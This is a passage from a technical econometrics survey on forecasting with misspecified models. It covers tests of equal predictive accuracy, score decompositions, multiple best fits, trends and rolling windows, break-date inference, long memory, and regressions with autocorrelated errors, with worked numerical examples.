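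Two forecasts can rank differently at the pseudo-true parameters than at estimated parameters. Suppose the observations are independent with mean $\mu=0.05$ and standard deviation $\sigma=1$. A forecast of zero is misspecified and has an expected squared error of 1.0025. The sample mean of 100 observations comes from the correct model, but its expected squared error is 1.01. The forecast of zero is better until the estimation window reaches 400 observations. With a long enough evaluation period, a test at the pseudo-true parameters would still favour the model with the estimated mean, because its expected squared error at the true mean is 1.

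Giacomini and White limit the length of the estimation window while the number of forecasts grows. Estimation error then never disappears, which usually keeps the variance of the loss difference positive even for nested models. Their framework also covers Bayesian and nonparametric methods and allows the distribution of the data to change over time. Besides comparing average accuracy, they test whether anything known at the time of the forecast predicts which method will do better. They multiply each loss difference by variables known beforehand, such as the previous loss difference, and check whether the products average zero.

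The literature thus contains three hypotheses of equal accuracy. The last column applies each to the example, with rolling windows of 100 observations and $\sigma=1$.

| Hypothesis | Formula | When it is true in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy at the pseudo-true parameters | $E[d_{t+1}(\theta^*)]=0$ | $\mu=0$ |
| Equal average accuracy with estimated parameters | $E[d_{t+1}(\hat\theta_t)]=0$ | $\mu=0.1$ or $\mu=-0.1$ |
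| Equal accuracy given the past | $E[d_{t+1}(\hat\theta_t)\mid\text{past}]=0$ | Never |

The choice between them can change the ranking of two models, as *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) also points out.

### Objections to each hypothesis

For nested models, a hypothesis about the pseudo-true parameters is equivalent to the hypothesis that the extra coefficients are zero. An out-of-sample test checks this indirectly. Hansen and Timmermann show that, in large samples, the nested statistic is the difference between two ordinary Wald statistics for those coefficients, one from the full sample and one from the first $R$ observations, plus a constant. They conclude that a conventional test would have greater power. Diebold, in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy Twenty Years Later*, likewise says that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, and prefers full-sample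 methods for comparing models.

The hypothesis about average accuracy with estimated parameters fits a forecaster's choice better, but whether it is true depends on the window length. Clark and McCracken object that Giacomini and White's theory excludes recursive estimation and requires a window that is small relative to the number of forecasts. They propose an alternative based on local misspecification, in which the extra coefficients shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt R$. In the example, with recursive estimation and $R=P=100$, the two forecasts are equally accurate on average at $\mu=0.083$. This break-even value is below 0.1 because the estimates improve during the evaluation period. Clark and McCracken's bootstrap imposes the break-even condition, but they prove its validity only for one extra predictor or for one-step errors of constant variance, and they assume no other kind of misspecification.

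The problem is more serious under the fixed scheme, where the forecaster estimates the mean once and never updates it. The estimation error $a$ then stays the same for every forecast, and the average loss difference converges to $\mu^2-a^2$. This limit is almost never zero in a particular sample, even if it averages zero over many samples, so the test statistic grows without limit. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample to earlier claims of normality in which the statistic diverges with probability one even though the hypothesis is true.

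The hypothesis that two forecasts are equally accurate given the past is even narrower. The difference in squared errors between forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ is $(f_2-f_1)(2y-f_1-f_2)$. If the forecasts differ, its conditional expectation is zero only if the true conditional mean is halfway between them. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, prove that rolling forecasts can't always meet this condition if the conditional mean depends on observations older than the window, as it does in the running example.

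McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructed a process that satisfies the hypothesis. One forecast is zero, the other is the average of the latest $R$ observations, and the mean of each new observation is half that average. He calls such examples strange. If the hypothesis held for two banks' inflation forecasts, the true conditional mean of inflation would have to equal the average of the two forecasts every month.

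Testing a hypothesis that is almost certainly false can still be useful if the test reliably detects important departures from it. In McCracken's simulations, however, the $t$-test usually rejected in well under 25% of samples with 175 or fewer forecasts when the forecaster's window length differed from the one that would make the hypothesis true.

Zhu and Timmermann also warn against using a variance formula that ignores autocorrelation. The formula is justified for one-step forecasts that are equally accurate given the past, but when they are equally accurate only on average, overlapping estimation windows make the loss differences autocorrelated. With strongly skewed shocks, three-observation windows and 100 forecasts, the uncorrected 5% test rejected a true hypothesis of equal average accuracy in 26% of samples. The Newey–West correction reduced this only to 20%, or to 7% with 20,000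 forecasts. A $t$-test on the averages of two halves of the evaluation period rejected in 6% of samples with 100 forecasts, but its critical value with only two averages is 12.7, so it will miss many real differences. For conditional tests several steps ahead, *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability* (Chen and Lai, 2026) avoids estimating the long-run variance by scaling the statistic with the fluctuations of its own cumulative sum. Its simulations show smaller size distortions and good power.

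The most relevant of the three hypotheses for choosing between two forecasting methods is that they are equally accurate on average when their parameters are estimated. Forecasters should test it with the window length they plan to use in practice and allow for autocorrelation in the loss differences.

### Separating miscalibration from discrimination

A difference in average loss does not show what is wrong with the worse forecast. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, split the average loss, which they call the score, into three parts:

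$$\text{score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

They regress the outcomes on the forecasts, using the same loss as for the evaluation, and treat the fitted values as recalibrated forecasts. Miscalibration is the reduction in loss from this recalibration. Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast, and discrimination is how much lower the loss of the recalibrated forecasts is, so higher discrimination is better.

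In the running example, the decomposition separates two effects of misspecification. The uncertainty is 1.25 in every row.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, whole past | 1.000 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One step, AR(1) | 1.050 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Two steps, iterated AR(1) | 1.282 | 0.032 | 0 |

The one-step AR(1) forecast is calibrated but uses too little information. The iterated two-step forecast has no information about the outcome, and it varies when it should be constant.

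Dimitriadis and Puke derive the joint large-sample distribution of the estimated components for two forecasts, which allows tests of equal miscalibration or equal discrimination. When the true components are positive, the distribution is normal, and estimating the recalibration regression does not change its variance. As in the case $F=0$, this is because the estimation minimises the loss used in the evaluation. The result holds even if the true relation between outcomes and forecasts is not linear.

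If a forecast is already calibrated, recalibration leaves it unchanged in large samples and the normal limit fails, as it does for nested models. In this case, for smooth losses, the estimated miscalibration multiplied by the sample size approaches a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. Since the forecaster does not know whether the forecast is calibrated, Dimitriadis and Puke combine the $p$-values for both cases, which gives valid but possibly conservative tests. The theory assumes stationary forecasts, an assumption that suits rolling estimation better than recursive.

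An application of the method uses daily returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022. The HAR model forecasts volatility from intraday prices, GARCH uses daily returns, and historical simulation takes the 1% quantile of the past 250 days. The last column gives the $p$-value of a standard calibration test, which checks whether a regression of outcomes on forecasts has intercept zero and slope one.

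| Forecast | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 0.001 |
| Variance, GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 0.991 |
| 1% quantile, HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| 1% quantile, GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| 1% quantile, historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

The HAR forecasts have the lowest (best) scores, but the calibration test rejects them. The only quantile forecast it does not reject is historical simulation, which has by far the worst score and reacts slowly to a crisis. Bank regulators rely on similar calibration tests, so Dimitriadis and Puke warn that regulation can favour the less informative forecast.

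The decomposition can also reveal differences that a comparison of total scores misses. Professional forecasters of US inflation have better average scores than the consumers in the Michigan survey, but the difference is typically not significant. Dimitriadis and Puke find that the two groups are similarly calibrated and that the professionals discriminate significantly better.

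## Breaks, trends and other cases in which the usual theory fails

The usual large-sample theory assumes that one parameter value fits best, that this value stays the same as the sample grows, that the fit worsens smoothly around it, and that dependence between observations fades quickly. When one of these assumptions fails, the estimate can jump between values, drift without limit, or converge much more slowly.

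### Two best fits

Suppose every observation is +2 or −2 with equal probability, and the forecaster fits a Cauchy distribution with scale one and unknown centre θ. Its density is proportional to $1/(1+(y-\theta)^2)$, which has much heavier tails than a normal density. Up to a constant, the expected log-likelihood is

$$-\tfrac12\log\big\{[1+(2-\theta)^2][1+(2+\theta)^2]\big\}=-\tfrac12\log\big\{(5+\theta^2)^2-16\theta^2\big\}.$$

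It is highest when $\theta^2=3$, so the model has two best values, 1.73 and −1.73.

The more common outcome in the sample determines the sign of the estimate. Each +2 beyond the number of −2s multiplies the likelihood of a centre of 1.73, relative to one of −1.73, by about 14. With 55 observations of +2 and 45 of −2, the likelihood ratio is more than 200 billion, and a Bayesian with a symmetric prior would be practically certain that the centre is positive. Yet doubling a large sample has a 25% chance of changing the sign of the estimate, however large the sample is.

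Freedman and Diaconis (1982) gave examples of this kind in *On Inconsistent M-Estimators*, where the density has several peaks and the criterion is not convex. Mizera (1994) explains in *On Consistent M-Estimators* that the criterion in these examples has two equally deep minima, and the estimate keeps moving between them as data accumulate. Yao (2019) gave the two-point version in *The second coming of Cauchy*. Bayesian estimates have the same problem. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior eventually concentrates on the set of best values but need not settle on any limit within it.

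One remedy is to fit a wider Cauchy distribution. Mizera finds that the best centre is unique for every symmetric distribution if the scale is more than 1.23 times the median absolute deviation from the median. In the two-point example, any scale of at least 2 makes zero the only best centre. As a point forecast, zero has an expected squared error of 4, compared with 7 for 1.73. The wider Cauchy distribution is less attractive as a density forecast, because its density is highest midway between the two values that occur. Yao, who wants to predict observations, regards convergence to this middle value as the real failure, whereas Diaconis and Freedman (1986), who were estimating a true centre, treat it as the goal in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*.

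For density forecasts, the forecaster can keep both fits and average them. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (2020) chooses the weights by predictive performance. When half the data came from a Cauchy distribution centred at 10 and half from one centred at −10, the method gave one of the two fits a weight of 0.52. In the two-point example, equal weights raise the expected log score by 0.69 nats per observation over either fit alone. The forecaster must first find all the competing fits, which is harder with many parameters.

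### A best fit that moves with the sample

When the data have a trend, the model's best parameter values can keep changing as the sample grows. Suppose $y=t^2$ and the forecaster fits a straight line by least squares to observations spread evenly from time 0 to time $n$. The best line has slope $n$ and intercept $-n^2/6$, so more data change the line being estimated instead of giving a better estimate of the same line.

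The line explains 94% of the variance of $y$ at every $n$, and its root mean squared error within the sample is $0.075n^2$. At the end of the sample, however, it is too low by

$$n^2-\Big(n\cdot n-\frac{n^2}{6}\Big)=\frac{n^2}{6},$$

which is more than twice the typical error. Half a sample length later, at $t=1.5n$, the true value is $2.25n^2$ and the forecast is $1.33n^2$. The shortfall of $0.92n^2$ is 12 times the typical error within the sample.

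A good fit within the sample is weak evidence that a model will extrapolate well, because least squares balances errors of opposite sign over the observed range. A straight line fitted to a quadratic trend that curves upward is too low at both ends of the sample and too high in the middle. Beyond the sample, nothing offsets the curvature, and the error grows with the square of the distance. The curve is visible in the residuals, but they can't show whether it will continue. A quadratic model would forecast perfectly if it did, but badly if growth later levelled off.

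Holding back the end of the sample is a better check. If the forecaster fits the line to the first two-thirds of the sample, its forecast of the final observation is too low by $0.41n^2$, again 12 times the typical error in the fitted part. This reveals the problem, but the shortfall is still less than half the error at $1.5n$.

A rolling window keeps the forecast error from growing with the length of the series. With the latest $w$ observations, one period apart, the one-step forecast is too low by $(w+1)(w+2)/6$. However, the estimate is noisier because it uses fewer observations. The table gives the extra expected squared error, as a multiple of the noise variance, when independent noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 is added to $t^2$.

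| Window | From the wrong trend | From estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.275 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.035 | 0.131 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.064 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 45.8 | 0.020 | 45.8 |

The best window has 32 observations, but finding it requires knowing the curvature and the noise. The approximation by Martinez Estrada needs only moments of the data, not the form of the data-generating process. The forecaster can also compare windows by their past forecast errors. With either method, a window that suits one-step forecasts may be too long for ten-step forecasts, because the bias grows faster with the horizon in a longer window.

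### Break dates when change is gradual

Forecasters often allow for change by letting a regression's coefficients jump once, at a date they estimate by least squares. Koo and Seo (2015), in *Structural-break models under mis-specification*, treat this model as an approximation to a process that may change continuously or in jumps. They show that the estimator then converges to its best-fitting value at a rate no faster than the cube root of the sample size $T$.

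Suppose the break date is off by a fraction $\delta$ of the sample, which puts $T\delta$ observations on the wrong side. If the mean really jumps, each misplaced observation raises the expected sum of squares by a fixed amount, so the total increase is proportional to $T\delta$. The noise in those observations changes the sum by about $\sqrt{T\delta}$, which can outweigh this increase only if $T\delta$ is small. The estimated date is therefore within a few observations of the true date, however long the sample.

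If the mean changes smoothly, the best date is where it passes the midpoint between the two fitted levels. Observations near that date fit either level almost equally well. The cost per misplaced observation is then proportional to δ, and the total cost to $T\delta^2$. Noise and cost balance when

$$T\delta^2\approx\sqrt{T\delta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\approx T^{-1/3}.$$

Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, derive the limiting distribution of the estimated split point when a step function is fitted to a smooth curve with independent observations. It is the distribution of the location of the maximum of a random path minus a parabola, which is not normal. The estimated levels on the two sides converge at the cube-root rate, as the split point does, because an error in the split point shifts both levels.

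For example, let the mean rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the sample, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25. The best-fitting single break is in the middle, with a mean of 0.25 before it and 0.75 after it. By Banerjee and McKeague's formula, 95% of estimated dates fall within $T^{-1/3}$ of the sample length from the middle, which is 100 observations either way when $T=1{,}000$. Jushan Bai's commonly used interval, which assumes a real jump, would extend only about four observations either way. Halving the error as a fraction of the sample takes eight times as much data, instead of the usual four times.

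The ordinary bootstrap fails here, but subsampling works. The forecaster re-estimates the date on many random subsamples of size $m$, drawn without replacement, and multiplies the deviations from the full-sample estimate by $(m/n)^{1/3}$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $m=125$, this factor is one half. The subsample must be small relative to the full sample, and Banerjee and McKeague warn that the choice of $m$ strongly affects the interval. The best split point must also be unique. If $y$ has mean $x^2$ and $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, there are two, at ±0.71.

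A forecaster also rarely knows whether a change was abrupt or just fast. Song, Banerjee and Kosorok (2014), in *Asymptotics for change-point models under varying degrees of mis-specification*, study curves that become steeper as the sample grows. A fixed steep curve looks like a jump in a small sample and is recognizably smooth only in a large one. Their subsampling method therefore also estimates the rate of convergence from the data. For example, if eight times as many observations halve the spread of the estimates, the cube-root rate applies. Estimating the rate adds another source of error to the interval.

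### Forecasting without a reliable break date

Even a precise estimate of the best-fitting break may not give a good forecast, because the date that best fits the whole sample need not be the best place to start an estimation window. In the example of the rising mean, the break model has a level of 0.75 after the break, but the mean at the end of the sample is 1. The average of the latest 50 observations estimates that final mean with a root mean squared error of only 0.043.

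In a 2013 working paper, Koo and Seo propose averaging instead of relying on one estimated break date. They relate the idea to bagging, which averages predictions over resampled data sets. Their scheme compared favourably with other current methods on several macroeconomic series.

Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, describe Koo and Seo's approach as similar to their own, which gives equal weight to every candidate date from $L$ to $U$:

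$$\hat y_{T+1}=\frac{1}{U-L+1}\sum_{s=L}^{U}\hat\beta_{s+1:T}^{\top}x_T .$$

Here $\hat\beta_{s+1:T}$ uses only the observations after date $s$, and $x_T$ contains the latest predictors. All the forecasts use the most recent observations but only some use the older ones, so recent data get more weight. Altansukh and Osborn take the candidate dates from a confidence set for the break. Koo and Seo argue against this because such sets have poor coverage when the break model is wrong.

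With the rising mean, averaging the forecasts from windows that start at each date from the middle of the sample to 95% of the way through gives about 0.86, which is better than 0.75 but worse than the 50-observation window. Altansukh and Osborn report that combining windows generally works well when breaks are small, frequent or recent, but can do relatively poorly after a large break. The date of a large break is easy to find, and the data from before it mostly make the forecast worse. Still, a short window of only post-break data gives imprecise coefficients, and including some earlier observations often lowers the total error.

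A long autoregression can adapt to a break without being given its date. In *(When) Do Long Autoregressions Account for Changes in Parameters?*, Demetrescu and Hassler (2013) fit an autoregression that ignores a break in the mean, and let the number of lags grow with the sample. Each estimated coefficient still converges to its true value, but their sum converges to one. The fitted model therefore no longer pulls its forecasts back towards the average of the whole sample, and the forecasts converge to the right values after the break. The drawback is that the model has many coefficients to estimate.

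### Long memory

In a series with long memory, autocorrelations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. Fractional models describe this with a parameter $d$ between 0 and 0.5, which makes the autocorrelation at lag $k$ fall in proportion to $k^{2d-1}$. A negative $d$ describes antipersistence, a tendency for movements to reverse. The model also needs a short-run part, such as a few autoregressive or moving-average terms, and misspecifying this part distorts the estimate of $d$.

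In 2006, Willa Chen and Rohit Deo derived the consequences of misspecification for one estimator and Gaussian series with long memory. *Issues in the Estimation of Mis-Specified Models of Fractionally Integrated Processes* (Martin, Nadarajah and Poskitt, 2014) extends their results to three more estimators, including maximum likelihood, and to short memory, antipersistence and non-Gaussian data. All four estimators converge to the same pseudo-true value and have the same limiting distribution, which depends on $d^*$, the true $d$ minus the pseudo-true $d$.

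The critical value is $d^*=0.25$. The errors of the best-fitting model have memory parameter $d^*$, so their autocorrelations at lag $k$ fall like $k^{2d^*-1}$. The variance of the estimate involves the sum of the squared autocorrelations. These squares fall like $k^{4d^*-2}$, so their sum is finite only if $d^*$ is below 0.25.

Suppose we fit a fractional model with no short-run part to a fractional process whose short-run part is a moving average with coefficient θ and shock variance one. Martin and colleagues' formulas then give the following results.

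| θ | $d^*$ | One-step error variance | Rate of convergence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.17 | 1.03 | $\sqrt n$ | Normal |
| −0.445 | 0.25 | 1.06 | $\sqrt{n/\log^3 n}$ | Normal |
| −0.7 | 0.37 | 1.15 | $n^{0.26}/\log n$ | Not normal |

In the last row, increasing the sample from a thousand to a million observations reduces the random error in the estimate of $d$ only about threefold, instead of the usual 32-fold. If the true $d$ is 0.2, the estimate converges to −0.17, and the forecaster concludes that a series with long memory is antipersistent. The one-step forecasts are only moderately worse, because they depend mostly on short-run behaviour, which the estimate of $d$ shifts to fit.

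A richer short-run part can lower $d^*$. Adding one autoregressive term reduces it from 0.37 to 0.29 when θ = −0.7, and from 0.17 to 0.01 when θ = −0.3. When θ = −0.7, $d^*$ is still above the critical value, so the usual intervals remain invalid. Martin and colleagues show how to compute the non-normal limit numerically, but to use it a forecaster would need to know $d^*$, which depends on the unknown true process.

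The choice of estimator also matters in finite samples. In their simulations, a least-squares method based on one-step errors was the most accurate when the mean of the series was known. When the mean had to be estimated, a frequency-domain method that does not depend on the mean did best overall. Long memory makes the mean hard to estimate, even when the model is correct. With $d=0.4$, halving the standard error of the estimated mean takes about a thousand times as much data.

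### Regression with autocorrelated errors

Statistical offices often forecast economic series with a regression whose errors follow an ARMA model. The regressors might represent trading days, holidays or outliers. Both the regression and the error model can be wrong. In *Properties of Forecast Errors and Estimates of Misspecified RegARIMA and Intermediate Memory*, Findley (2003) proves convergence under weak conditions: the sample autocovariances of the true error series must converge, and this series must be uncorrelated with the regressors in the limit. The average squared forecast error then converges uniformly over compact sets of short-memory error models, and the estimates approach the values that minimise its limit.

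The regressors may include trends, periodic effects and short-lived ones such as outlier dummies. The coefficients of short-lived regressors can't be estimated consistently, but Findley shows that they don't affect the limiting forecast-error variance. Omitted regressors must not grow over time, which rules out omitting a trend like the one in $y=t^2$.

Findley's *Asymptotic Stationarity Properties of Out-of-Sample Forecast Errors of Misspecified RegARIMA Models* also derives the limit when the forecaster re-estimates the model before each forecast. In one of its examples, an AR(1) omits a regressor that alternates between 1 and −1. Adding 0.5 times this regressor to the running example's moving average lowers the best AR(1) coefficient from 0.4 to 0.17 and raises the one-step error variance from 1.05 to 1.46.

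Findley's second main result compares ordinary and generalized least squares estimates of the regression coefficients. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared regression residuals. Generalized least squares first filters the outcome and regressors with the error model, so it minimises the squared one-step forecast errors. When an omitted regressor is correlated with an included one, the two methods generally converge to different coefficients, and generalized least squares has the lower one-step error.

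Suppose the outcome is $y_t=x_t+s_t+e_t$. The forecaster includes the regressor $x_t=s_t+w_t$ but omits $s_t$, a slow-moving influence that follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9 and variance 1. The terms $w_t$ and $e_t$ are independent noise with variances 1 and 0.1, respectively. The forecaster knows future values of $x_t$ and models the regression errors as an AR(1).

| Method | Coefficient on $x_t$ | Error variance, one step | Error variance, distant horizon |
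|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Generalized least squares | 1.11 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

One step ahead, the latest regression error provides much of the information about $s_t$, so the coefficient on $x_t$ doesn't have to account for it. At a distant horizon, that error is much less informative, and the larger coefficient gives better forecasts. The advantage of generalized least squares therefore depends on the horizon. Findley also considers a version that minimises errors several steps ahead.

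Whether 1.50 is biased depends on what the forecaster intends the coefficient to measure, an ambiguity that Findley points out. It is biased if the target is the coefficient of 1 that the equation gives $x_t$. But the omitted influence can be split into $0.5x_t$ and a remainder uncorrelated with $x_t$. In this equally valid description of the same data, the coefficient on $x_t$ is 1.50 and ordinary least squares is unbiased.
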